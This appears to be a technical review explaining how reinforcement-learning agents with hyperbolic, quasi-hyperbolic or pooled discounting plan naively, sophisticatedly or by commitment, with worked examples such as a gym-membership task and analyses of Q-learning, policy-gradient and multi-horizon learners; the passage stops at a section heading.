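# Naive, sophisticated or committed: how trained AI agents plan when their discounting is not exponential

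## Three ways to plan when preferences change with time

An agent plans time-inconsistently when its ranking of future options changes as time passes, even though it learns nothing new. The plan it ranks first on Monday might not rank first on Tuesday. The usual cause is how the agent discounts rewards, meaning how much less weight it gives them the later they come. Economists have studied the problem since the 1950s in how people save, overspend and put off chores. It also matters for artificial agents, because researchers have built learning programs that discount as people seem to, and because a program that serves several people may have to average the goals of patient and impatient ones.

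An agent whose preferences change with time can plan in one of three ways. A naive agent takes the first step of today's best plan as if it would follow the rest, then does the same tomorrow with tomorrow's best plan. A sophisticated agent takes the step that is best given what it will in fact do later. A committed agent stays with the plan that was best at the start. In a trained agent, the training method and the network's inputs can determine which of these patterns it follows, even if nobody chose one deliberately.

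### Rewards, policies and discount functions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, describes a task as a set of states. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a next state, sometimes by chance. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. A task is episodic if every policy reaches an end state within some fixed number of steps. An agent "prefers" one course of action to another here only in the sense that the first has the larger discounted total reward.

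The discount function d(t) is the weight the agent gives now to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Four forms matter:

- Exponential: d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor.
- Hyperbolic: d(t) = 1/(1+kt), with k above 0. One more step of delay costs a lot when the reward is near and little when it is far. With k = 1, the first step halves the weight, while the step from t = 9 to t = 10 multiplies it by 10/11.
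- Quasi-hyperbolic: d(0) = 1 and d(t) = βδ^t for later steps. Everything that is not immediate takes a single cut of β, and exponential discounting does the rest. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes, economists use this form because it approximates the hyperbolic curve and keeps the algebra tractable.
- Pooled: d(t) = Σ w_i γ_i^t, a weighted average of the exponential discount functions of several principals, the people for whom the agent acts.

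The hyperbolic and pooled forms are closely related, because 1/(1+t) is exactly the equal-weight average of γ^t over all γ from 0 to 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) uses this kind of identity to approximate a hyperbolic agent with a finite set of exponential ones, which gives a sum of the same form as the pooled function.

Reinforcement learning nearly always uses exponential discounting. Economists treat the discount factor γ as a fact about someone's preferences that they need to estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that engineers often treat it as a tuning parameter, because a γ below 1 keeps endless sums of reward finite and makes value estimates converge.

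### Preference reversals and Strotz's theorem

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather take $100 at once than wait a day for $110. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use this example, and hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day reproduces it. At first the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44. On day 30 the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55. The two are worth the same nine days before the first payment (100/10 = 110/11), and after that the $100 is worth more. This is a preference reversal, because only the time left until the payments has changed. An exponential discounter with n days to go compares 100γ^n with 110γ^(n+1). The factor γ^n cancels, so the preference depends only on whether γ exceeds 10/11 and stays the same as the payments approach.

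Exponential discounting is the only kind under which a plan always stays optimal as time passes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and may revise the plan at any moment. In the best plan, marginal utility at each date grows at the same proportional rate as the discount function falls at that date's distance from the present. Each date gets closer as time passes, so the old plan stays optimal only if the discount function falls at the same proportional rate at every distance, which means it must be exponential.

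In discrete time, suppose a reward r at delay t ties with a larger reward R at delay t+1, so that d(t)·r = d(t+1)·R. If rankings never change, the two must still tie one step later: d(t−1)·r = d(t)·R. So d(t+1)/d(t) = d(t)/d(t−1), which means every step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Lattimore and Hutter build their general proof from pairs of rewards like this one.

Strotz's theorem applies only if the agent measures delay from the present moment, so that the count restarts at every step. Lattimore and Hutter show that any discount function gives consistent plans if the agent instead measures delay from the start of the episode, because a reward due at step 10 then keeps the weight d(10) even as it gets closer. An agent described as "hyperbolic" may therefore be time-consistent or time-inconsistent.

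Whether an agent's clock should run from the start or reset depends on why the agent discounts. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) interprets d(t) as the probability that a reward is still available after time t. If the risk of losing the reward is constant but unknown, averaging over the possible risks can produce a hyperbolic curve. An agent that has reached time t has evidence that the risk is low, and should weight a reward at a later time s by d(s)/d(t). This weighting uses a clock that runs from the start, so under this interpretation an agent that resets its clock ignores that evidence. Human impatience looks different. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) models it as a bias towards the present, whenever that is, so the clock resets each day and the conflict between earlier and later preferences is real.

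### The three modes defined

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines the three modes exactly in order to study how far an observer can infer an agent's goals from its actions. In slightly simplified notation, let h be the history of states and actions so far and n its length. Let V_m(π, h) be the expected reward from h onwards under policy π, where a reward t further steps away gets the weight d(m+t). Delays are measured from the current step if m = 0 and from the start of the history if m = n. Let Q_m(π, h, a) be the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows π.

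- π is committed if, after every history h, no other policy π′ has V_n(π′, h) > V_n(π, h).
- π is naive if, for every history h and every action a that π may take there, some policy π* that maximises V_0(π*, h) may also take a.
- π is sophisticated if, after every history h, it takes only actions that maximise Q_0(π, h, a).

The committed policy measures delay from the first step, while the naive and sophisticated policies measure it from the current step. These two differ in what the agent assumes about later steps. A naive agent assumes it will follow whichever plan ranks first now, and a sophisticated agent assumes it will follow its actual policy, π. The sophisticated policy is therefore defined as an equilibrium, in which each action π chooses must be best given that π also chooses the later ones, whereas the other two policies are each defined as a maximum. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated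 Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes the same point about people. Both types give the same extra weight to the present, and they differ only in that the sophisticated type is realistic about how it will act later.

Names for these three ways of planning vary. Economists call naive and sophisticated planners "naifs" and "sophisticates". *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes sophisticated behaviour as an "intrapersonal equilibrium", the outcome of a game among one person's successive selves. In control theory, Lesmana and Pun's *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) contrasts a subgame-perfect equilibrium policy with a "pre-commitment" policy, and mentions a "dynamically optimal" policy that matches the naive pattern. Lattimore and Hutter call the naive policy the "mixed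 policy", and Skalse and Abate call the committed one "resolute".

The meaning of "consistent" varies between papers. Moghimi and colleagues call the committed plan time-consistent. Strotz, like Lesmana and Pun, uses "consistent planning" for the sophisticated strategy, which is nearly the opposite. Lattimore and Hutter apply "time-consistent" to discount functions, and O'Donoghue and Rabin apply it to people who discount exponentially.

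Strotz used "precommitment" to mean an act by which a person binds his later self or sets a penalty for departing from a plan, such as joining a savings plan that is costly to leave. Such an act is a commitment device. A committed policy in the sense defined above needs no device, because it never re-ranks its options. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that only sophisticated people have a reason to pay for one, since naive people expect to follow their plans anyway.

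### The gym problem

Skalse and Abate illustrate the definitions with a three-state task. In the first state, the agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). If it buys, it reaches a second state, where it can exercise (−16) or go home (0). If it exercises, it reaches a third state and receives the benefit (+30). The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1+t), so the weights on the first three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

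| Course of action | Value at the start | Value after buying, with the clock reset |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | no longer possible |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | −16 + 15 = −1 |

At the start, the agent prefers to buy the membership and exercise. Once it has the membership, the effort of exercise is immediate and counts in full, so the agent prefers to go home.

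The committed agent buys and exercises. It still measures time from the start when it reaches the second state, so exercise and its benefit count for −8 + 10 = 2, against 0 for going home. The naive agent also buys, because the best plan begins with buying. In the second state it measures time from the present, finds that exercise is now worth −1, and goes home without using what it bought. The sophisticated agent works backwards. It would go home in the second state, so buying would lead to −1, and it goes home at once instead. Measured from the start, the committed agent gets 1, the sophisticated agent 0 and the naive agent −1. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 produces the same three behaviours.

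Under exponential discounting, the three kinds of agent behave the same way. Exercising is worthwhile in the second state if 30γ > 16, which needs γ above about 0.53. The whole plan is worth starting if 30γ² − 16γ − 1 > 0, which needs γ above about 0.59. An exponential agent above this second threshold buys and exercises, and one below it goes home. None buys and then leaves. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under exponential discounting, a policy that is optimal in the ordinary sense, committed, naive or sophisticated is all four. Changing the clock from 0 to n multiplies every value by γ^n, which doesn't change any rankings, so an agent that assumes it will follow today's best plan is right.

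O'Donoghue and Rabin found that foresight helps when the costs of an act are immediate, as in the gym example, but can hurt when the rewards are immediate. Suppose an agent can collect one prize at any of four successive steps, and the prize grows from 4 to 6, then 10, then 16. Let β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so that any reward that isn't immediate counts for half. The committed agent waits for the 16. The naive agent passes up 4 and 6 because it expects to wait for the 16, which is worth 8 to it at those steps, but at the third step it prefers the immediate 10. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 10 at the third step, so waiting at the second step is worth only 5, and it would take the 6 instead. Waiting at the first step is therefore worth only 3, so it takes the 4.

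Naive planning can also fail badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts rewards at this step and the next in full and ignores everything beyond. At each step it can stop and collect a reward, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. A naive agent always sees a better reward one step ahead, so it never stops and never receives anything. The same task has exactly two sophisticated policies. One stops at every odd step and the other at every even step, because waiting makes sense only if the agent will stop at the next step. The first earns 1/2 and the second 2/3, so two sophisticated agents can act differently in the same task even with the same discounting.

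### Policies with and without a clock

A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time or the path that led there. Skalse and Abate prove that every episodic task has a deterministic stationary naive policy and a deterministic stationary sophisticated policy, whatever the discount function. They prove the sophisticated case by constructing the policy. They sort the states by the longest path that remains to the end, then work backwards from the states closest to the end, choosing the best action in each state given the later choices. If episodes are certain to end but have no fixed maximum length, a stationary sophisticated policy still exists, though it may have to randomise.

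Every episodic task also has a committed policy, but sometimes none that is stationary. In Skalse and Abate's example, the agent can take 2 now or 3 one step later in a particular state. It starts some episodes in that state and reaches it after two steps in others. With d(t) = 1/(1+t), a committed agent that starts there compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it arrives at step two, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. Its choice in the same state must therefore depend on the time.

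A network whose only input is the current state must produce the same output for a given state at step zero and at step two, so in a task like this one it cannot learn the committed policy, however long it trains. It would also need the step count or a memory of the path so far. In the gym problem, each state occurs at only one time, so a network that has only the state could still learn the committed policy.

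This issue has already come up with the multi-horizon learner of Fedus and colleagues (2019), a well-known design that learns values for many exponential discount factors at once and combines them into a hyperbolic estimate. Its policy is stationary. Moghimi and colleagues object that the learner optimizes an objective that resets at every step, so it may not be optimal for any single fixed objective. They built a version that measures delays from the start and takes the time as an input. It beat the resetting version in 39 of 50 Atari video games, with a median gain of about 18%. It kept a considerable advantage when the resetting agent was also given the time, which suggests that the gain came from measuring delays from the start rather than from the extra information.

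Moghimi and colleagues and Schultheis and colleagues both add that a static policy cannot model preference reversal. This is true when reversal means choosing differently in the same state at a different elapsed time, as in the example with 2 and 3, but not in the gym problem, where an agent with a stationary naive policy buys the membership and then abandons it.

A second difficulty comes from the local rule that standard learning algorithms use, in which the value of a state is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. A committed agent can use a similar rule if its values also depend on the time, with d(t+1)/d(t) in place of γ. Skalse and Abate point out that no such rule exists in general for the naive and sophisticated Q-values, because the next state's value, with the clock reset, uses weights that do not match those of the present step. Designers have to approximate or extend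 the rule, and the agent's planning mode can depend on how they do it. Lesmana and Pun say that the theoretical "optimality" of the policy that multi-horizon hyperbolic agents learn is unknown.

All three definitions are conditions on a policy, however the agent computes it, so the planning mode is a property of behaviour. A lookup table that assigns "go home" to the first two states of the gym problem is sophisticated, though it contains no model of anyone's future choices. A network could also become sophisticated without such a model, if training made it less likely to buy memberships that it then wasted. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes a somewhat similar procedure. It turns a naive strategy for deciding when to stop into the sophisticated one over repeated rounds. Each round brings the strategy at least one step closer, so a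 problem with T periods needs at most T−1 rounds.

Conversely, an agent that correctly predicts in writing that it will give in, but still buys the membership and then goes home, has behaved naively. The definitions also cover what an agent would do in situations it never enters. An agent that goes home at once may be a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter or an impatient exponential one. With γ between 0.53 and 0.59, the exponential discounter would have exercised if given the membership.

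## What learners with a single value estimate converge to

Q-learning, the standard value-based method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After each step it moves the estimate towards a backup target, r + γ max Q(s′, b), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. Taking the maximum amounts to predicting that the agent, once in s′, will pick the action it ranks highest there. With a single exponential discount factor, this prediction is correct and the agent would have chosen the same action in advance, so naive, sophisticated and committed planning coincide. With any other discount function, the action the agent would choose today for tomorrow may differ from the one it will choose tomorrow. The designer must decide which action the target uses, and that choice helps determine the planning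 mode.

### Why the Bellman recursion fails

Q-learning relies on the Bellman recursion, a local rule that links each state's value to the next state's. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, trace its failure under non-exponential discounting to the fact that only exponential discounting is both multiplicative and time-homogeneous. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. Discounting is multiplicative if D(s, t) = D(s, u) · D(u, t) for every time u in between, and it is time-homogeneous if D(s, t) depends only on the delay t − s.

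The recursion needs the multiplicative property. An agent that measures delay from the start of the episode has this property because it uses the weighting D(s, t) = d(t)/d(s), as Schultheis and colleagues do. An agent that measures delay from the current step is time-homogeneous, but the recursion holds for it only if its discounting is exponential.

In the gym problem with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 to an agent that has just bought the membership, but −8 + 15 = 7 to an agent that is still deciding whether to buy. No positive discount factor turns −1 into 7, so the learner can't compute the earlier value by discounting the later one.

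Replacing γ with d(1) and leaving the rest of Q-learning alone makes the agent discount exponentially, because the update multiplies by d(1) again at every further step. Here the agent's discount factor is 0.5, and it goes home at once, as a sophisticated agent would. The two agents differ if the gym sells a membership that forces the buyer to exercise. The exponential agent values the membership at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 and refuses, while the sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent values it at 6 and buys.

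### One formula, three agents

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting makes the choice of planning mode easy to see, because it is exponential apart from the single cut of β. The present value of an action is therefore

r + βδV(s′),

where V(s′) is an ordinary exponentially discounted value, counted from the next step. V has to be the value of some way of continuing, and the formula leaves open which one.

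If the agent learns V by standard Q-learning with factor δ, V is the value of the best δ-discounted policy from s′ onwards. An agent that acts on r + βδV at every step is naive. It plans to follow the δ-optimal policy from the next step onwards, but at that step it applies β again.

Suppose instead that V is the value of what the agent will actually do from s′ onwards. An agent that then picks the action with the highest r + βδV is sophisticated, because each of its actions is best given how it will act later. V and the policy now depend on each other, so the learner has to find a consistent pair.

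A committed agent chooses its first action as the naive agent does, by maximizing r + βδV with the same V, and follows the δ-optimal policy from the second step on. It plans this way because, at the start, all later rewards carry the same factor β, which cancels out when the agent compares them with each other.

In the gym problem, the best δ-discounted continuation after buying is to exercise, worth −16 + 30 = 14.

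| Agent | Policy that V measures | When β applies | Value of buying | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | δ-optimal policy | every step | −1 + 0.5 · 14 = 6 | buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | its own policy | every step | −1 + 0.5 · 0 = −1 | goes home at once |
| Committed | δ-optimal policy | first step only | −1 + 0.5 · 14 = 6 | buys and exercises |

The code for a naive agent and a sophisticated agent can differ by a single line. Let Z(s, a) be the δ-discounted value estimate for taking action a in state s. Both agents choose the action with the largest (1−β)r + βZ, which equals r + βδV. The naive agent updates Z towards r + δ max Z(s′, b), while the sophisticated agent updates it towards r + δZ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action it will take in s′. Sarsa, the textbook method for estimating the value of the policy an agent is following, also uses this second target.

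More training doesn't correct the naive agent's mistake. When it isn't exploring, the agent buys the membership, goes home and loses 1 every episode. This loss doesn't lower its estimate of 14, which correctly measures what it could earn after buying. As long as the agent sometimes exercises while exploring, more experience only makes that estimate more precise.

### Learning to commit

*Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) proves that, in any task with finitely many states and actions, every policy has the same quasi-hyperbolic value as some policy that uses one rule at the first step and a second, unchanging rule afterwards. The best such policy starts with an action that maximises r + βδV and then follows the δ-optimal policy, and neither rule needs to randomise. A committed quasi-hyperbolic agent therefore needs to know only whether it is at the first step, not the full step count.

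Eshwar's algorithm learns two tables at once, the ordinary table Z and a second table that moves towards (1−β)r + βZ. If rewards are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, both tables converge to the correct values with probability 1. This guarantee is as strong as the one for ordinary Q-learning, because the difficult part of the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning.

Eshwar tested the algorithm on a shop that can stock at most two items, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. An item costs 5 to buy, sells for 9 and costs 2 to hold unsold. With empty shelves, the learned policy orders one item on the first day and two on any later day. With one item in stock, it orders none on the first day and one on any later day. An exact calculation gave the same policy.

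The same two tables are enough for a naive agent. A shopkeeper agent that uses the first-day table every day is naive. With empty shelves, it orders one item and plans to restock fully from the next day on, but the next day it does the same again. By Eshwar's figures, it expects a discounted profit of 11.38 from empty shelves, but working through the same task shows that it gets 9.36. A committed agent and a naive one can therefore have identical learned numbers, and which kind an agent is depends on which table the program uses after the first step.

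For this shop, ordering by the first-day rule every day is also a sophisticated policy. Given that the shopkeeper will keep ordering so little, ordering one item when the shelves are empty is worth 9.36, and ordering two is worth 8.58. The naive and sophisticated shopkeepers would therefore behave the same way and differ only in the profit they expect.

### Learning an equilibrium

Sophisticated policies are harder to learn because the usual argument for policy iteration fails. Policy iteration evaluates a policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats. Under exponential discounting, a switch that helps in one state can't hurt in another. But in the gym problem, going home in the second state instead of exercising raises the value there from −1 to 0 and lowers the value of buying from 6 to −1.

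Lesmana and Pun avoid this by working backwards through a task with a fixed number of steps. Their backward policy iteration improves the last decision first, then improves each earlier one with the later decisions held fixed. Extra recursions link the values the agent assigns at different times. Lesmana and Pun prove that the procedure stops after finitely many rounds and that the resulting policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They also derive versions that learn from simulated experience and test them on choosing an investment portfolio. The method covers many sources of time inconsistency besides discounting, but it requires a last step to start from.

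Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, drop the fixed horizon and look for a stationary sophisticated policy, which they call a Markov perfect equilibrium. Theirs was the first algorithm to learn one without a model of the task. It repairs the Bellman recursion with one additional term. Let W(s, a) be the quasi-hyperbolic value of an action, and let r′ be the reward at the next step, when the agent takes a′. The target is

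r − (1−β)δr′ + δW(s′, a′).

The next step's value includes r′ at full weight, but in the present step r′ should be weighted by βδ. The middle term removes the difference. If the gym member exercises, the target for buying is −1 + 8 − 1 = 6. If it goes home, the target is −1.

The algorithm adjusts the policy quickly towards actions with high W while W changes slowly. Eshwar and colleagues prove that W stays bounded and that, if W and the policy both converge, the policy is an equilibrium. They don't prove that the two always converge, so this guarantee is weaker than the one for committed learning.

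Their two-state example, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, shows one obstacle. In state 1 the agent can wait, which gives no reward and always leads to state 2, or take a quick reward of 2, which leads to state 2 only half the time. State 2 gives a reward of 17 and leads back to state 1. If the agent will always wait in future, taking the quick reward now is worth 19.00 and waiting is worth 18.88. If it will always take the quick reward in future, waiting now is worth slightly more. Neither fixed habit is therefore an equilibrium. In equilibrium the agent chooses each action half the time, which makes both worth 18. A naive agent expects to wait in future, so it values the quick reward at 19, takes it on every visit and gets less than 17.

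A small change in β can alter what a sophisticated learner should settle on. In the same example, always taking the quick 2 is the only equilibrium at β = 0.3, but waiting becomes an equilibrium at β = 0.7.

Other tasks have several equilibria, and which one training reaches may depend on where it started or on chance. Eshwar and colleagues ran their algorithm repeatedly on a small inventory problem and found various equilibria. Skalse and Abate prove that two sophisticated policies for the same task can have different Q-values, and that averaging their action probabilities can produce a policy that isn't sophisticated. A single table of values therefore can't define sophisticated behaviour the way Q-values define optimal behaviour.

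Work in continuous time, most of it aimed at finance, has similar limits. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) shows that policy iteration can reach an equilibrium there if the objective includes a bonus for randomness. However, the bonus changes the problem being solved. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) do without the bonus in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*. Their learner alternates between improving a policy for a fixed forecast of its later behaviour and correcting the forecast to match the policy. They prove that the correction step converges, but not that the whole procedure does. In a portfolio task with non-exponential discounting, the learned policy came close to the theoretical equilibrium, but it varied noticeably more from run to run than a policy trained with exponential discounting.

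### The discount clock

Lattimore and Hutter cover both kinds of clock by letting the discount weights depend on the agent's age. An agent of age k gives weight d(k, t) to a reward at time t. This weight depends only on the delay t − k if the agent resets its clock, and only on t if it counts from the start.

Their main theorem is that such an agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each age k, there is a constant α(k) with d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t from k onwards. The agent's age may rescale the weights on the remaining rewards but not change their proportions. Counting time from the start satisfies the condition with α(k) = 1, and Strotz's theorem follows as the special case in which the clock resets.

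An agent that counts all rewards up to time 100 equally and ignores the rest is consistent, because its cut-off stays fixed. If it instead counts the rewards in the next 100 steps equally, its cut-off moves forward as it acts. This makes it inconsistent, and it can postpone a growing reward for ever. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth plan in this second way, though serious trouble seems rare in practice, probably because few games have rewards that grow with waiting.

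They also bound the damage when the weights are almost consistent. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights that ages j and k give to rewards still to come, and let t be a time after which the original plan has at most ε left to earn. Measured with the first step's weights, an agent that replans at every step loses at most

ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t)

compared with one that keeps to its first plan. Rounding errors in exponential weights therefore do little harm.

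Lattimore and Hutter's third theorem is that an agent whose weights change with age always has an equilibrium policy. This doesn't conflict with the two-state example, because they let the policy depend on the whole history. Their proof gives no method for finding an equilibrium. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) give a method for agents that discount exponentially at each age, with a factor that changes with age and eventually settles down. They also show that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With a constant discount factor, finding an optimal policy takes polynomial time.

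Skalse and Abate note that the naive Q-function is the committed Q-function evaluated at time zero. A network that has learned committed values with the step number as an input can therefore behave in either way after training, with the same weights. Its behaviour is committed if the step number advances at each step and naive if the step number is always set to zero.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if good rewards tend to follow it. They too need a clock for weighting those rewards. Suppose the designer scores each episode from its start, by the sum of d(t)r_t. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the policy's parameters θ is

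E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · Σ_{u≥t} d(u) r_u ].

This update improves the policy on the objective that a committed policy maximises. Training can produce a committed policy only if it doesn't get stuck and the network has the information about time that the task requires.

Resetting the clock replaces d(u) with d(u−t), so the inner sum estimates Q_0(π, h, a), the value of the action at the moment of choice if the agent's current policy makes all later choices. A sophisticated policy is defined using this value. When the policy is a table of softmax probabilities, the update to an action in a given state is proportional to how often the agent visits the state, times the action's probability, times the amount by which the action's Q_0 exceeds the policy's average there.

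Every stationary sophisticated policy is a fixed point of this update, because all the actions it uses are tied for the highest Q_0. A policy that always takes a worse action is also a fixed point, but an unstable one, because any small probability of a better action will grow. If learning settles at a stable fixed point, which this argument does not guarantee, the policy is therefore sophisticated in the states it visits.

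Eshwar and colleagues prove the central point only for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The extension to other discount functions is derived from the definitions. Their formula for the gradient of the start-of-episode score has a short-sighted part, with weight 1−β, and a patient part, with weight β. The short-sighted part affects only the states in which episodes begin, but with a resetting clock it affects every state. They deliberately use a resetting clock, and explain that this is why their algorithm finds an equilibrium instead of the policy that is best from the start.

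In the gym problem, let p be the probability of buying and q the probability of exercising after buying. Buying is worth 7q − 1 whether the discounting clock runs from the start or resets. If the clock runs from the start, exercising is worth 7 more than going home, so q rises, and p rises too once q exceeds 1/7. If the clock resets, exercising is worth 1 less than going home, so q falls.

The resetting learner can look naive partway through training. If it starts with q = 0.5, buying is worth 2.5, so p rises at first even as q falls. During this period the agent buys more memberships but uses a smaller share of them. Once q drops below 1/7, buying has negative value and p falls too. The agent then visits the second state less and less often, so its behaviour there may not have converged when training stops.

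Much existing software already treats each step as if it were the first. With exponential discounting, the exact gradient multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) reports that practitioners usually leave this factor out, and *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) describes the same habit. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, and that in some tasks it drives the policy towards the worst possible one. Under exponential discounting, the omission doesn't change which plan the agent prefers, but if the same code uses a hyperbolic discount function, the omission changes the target from a committed policy to a sophisticated one.

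*UGAE* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2023) has this mismatch. It adapts PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to arbitrary discount functions. Its stated objective is a discounted sum from the start of the episode, which calls for commitment, but its update restarts the discounting at each step.

The result also depends on a setting called λ, which controls how much the method relies on observed rewards rather than a learned value estimate. At λ = 1 the update uses observed rewards with a resetting clock, which favours sophisticated policies. At λ = 0 it uses r + d(1)V(s′). If V is learned from that target, this is the shortcut that turns any discount function into an exponential one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat the discrepancy as a bias in the estimates and prove that it stays finite when the discount weights have a finite sum. The weights of the plain hyperbolic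 function don't. Their experiments compare scores on standard benchmarks, so they don't show which planning mode the agents used.

### Learning from one's own lapses

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* gives a procedure that makes a naive agent sophisticated within T−1 rounds. In the first round the agent acts naively. In each later round it chooses the best action at every point, assuming it will afterwards act as it did in the previous round. The last real decision is correct from the start, because naive and sophisticated agents agree when only one choice remains. Earlier decisions become correct in later rounds, starting with those closest to the end.

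In the gym problem, the agent stops buying after one round, because it went home after buying and now values buying at −1.

When the prize grows from 4 to 6, 10 and then 16, a naive agent needs two rounds of correction to reach the sophisticated agent's choice. The first round moves its choice from 10 to 6, and the second moves it to 4. Correction makes the agent's forecasts accurate but reduces its prize, so a designer can't assume that an agent that learns from its lapses will earn more.

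The procedure requires only a record of the lapses that feeds into the value of earlier actions, not an explanation of why they happen. Whether a trained agent has this record depends on its learning rule. Sarsa and policy gradients with a resetting clock use what the agent actually did next, so a wasted membership counts against buying one. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, so it ignores the lapse. Two agents with the same experience and discount function can therefore differ in whether they stop buying memberships.

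The bound of T−1 rounds also depends on the problem having an end. In the two-state example of Eshwar and colleagues, an agent that has always waited prefers to take the quick 2, and one that has always taken the quick 2 prefers to wait. An agent that switches completely after each round will therefore alternate between the two habits forever. Their algorithm is meant to avoid this by changing its value estimates slowly, so that the agent can settle on the even mixture of the two.

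## What multi-horizon hyperbolic learners converge to

Hyperbolic discounting lacks the ordinary Bellman recursion, but a learner can work around this by keeping many exponential value estimates and taking a weighted sum of them. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues built such an agent in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). Each estimate has an ordinary discount factor and obeys the ordinary recursion, and only the sum is hyperbolic. Whether such an agent is naive, sophisticated or committed depends on which next action each estimate's backup target uses and on whether the weights change during the episode.

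### How the algorithm works

The algorithm starts from the identity

∫₀¹ u^(kt) du = 1/(1 + kt).

For a given u, the term u^(kt) is the exponential weight of a reward t steps away when the discount factor is u^k. Averaging these weights over all u from 0 to 1 gives the hyperbolic weight. The same holds for whole streams of reward. If an agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, its hyperbolic value is the average of its exponential values:

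Q_π(s, a; hyperbolic) = ∫₀¹ Q_π(s, a; u^k) du,

where the last argument on the right is the discount factor. Hyperbolic weights don't have a finite sum, so Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks whose episodes end.

No program can learn infinitely many values, so the agent approximates the integral:

1. The designer picks a grid of points u_i between 0 and 1, packed more closely towards the top. The published Atari settings use ten.
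2. The network gets one value head per point, with discount factor γ_i = u_i^k. The heads share the layers that process the game screen, and each adds only a light final layer.
3. All heads train at the same time on the same experience, each towards the reward plus γ_i times its own estimate for the next state.
4. The program adds up the heads, giving each the weight w_i = u_{i+1} − u_i. This treats the area under the curve as a row of rectangles.
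5. The agent takes the action with the highest sum.

The agent's discount function is therefore a weighted sum of the learners' exponentials, d(t) = Σ w_i γ_i^t, up to a constant factor. The method extends to any discount function that is a weighted average of exponentials. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had earlier combined exponential learners in a similar way to model animal behaviour, but their model samples among the learners instead of averaging them as this method does.

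A small grid can distort the discount function considerably. Moghimi and colleagues took their grid from code released by Fedus and colleagues, and describe it as u_i = 1 − b^i, starting from i = 0. The first point is therefore 0, and its head counts only the immediate reward. With their settings (ten heads, k = 0.05 and a top discount factor of 0.999), a direct calculation gives this head about a third of the total weight. A reward one step away then gets a weight of about 0.65 instead of the true hyperbola's 0.95, and a reward ten steps away gets 0.50 instead of 0.67. Over the first few steps, such an agent is closer to a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β near 2/3 than to the hyperbolic one its designers intended.

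### Discounting as unknown risk

Fedus and colleagues justify hyperbolic discounting as a response to a constant but unknown risk of dying, an argument that Peter Sozou published in 1998. If the agent knows the hazard rate λ, its chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If it doesn't know λ but believes it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its average chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1+kt). Other beliefs about λ give other discount functions. If every λ from 0 to k is equally likely, the function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

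On this reading, each head corresponds to one possible hazard rate λ, and its weight corresponds to the probability of that rate. Fedus and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, hyperbolic discounting in a safe environment gives the same value as no discounting in a dangerous one. In the dangerous environment, λ is drawn at random once at the start of each episode, and the agent never observes it.

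### One policy or one per head

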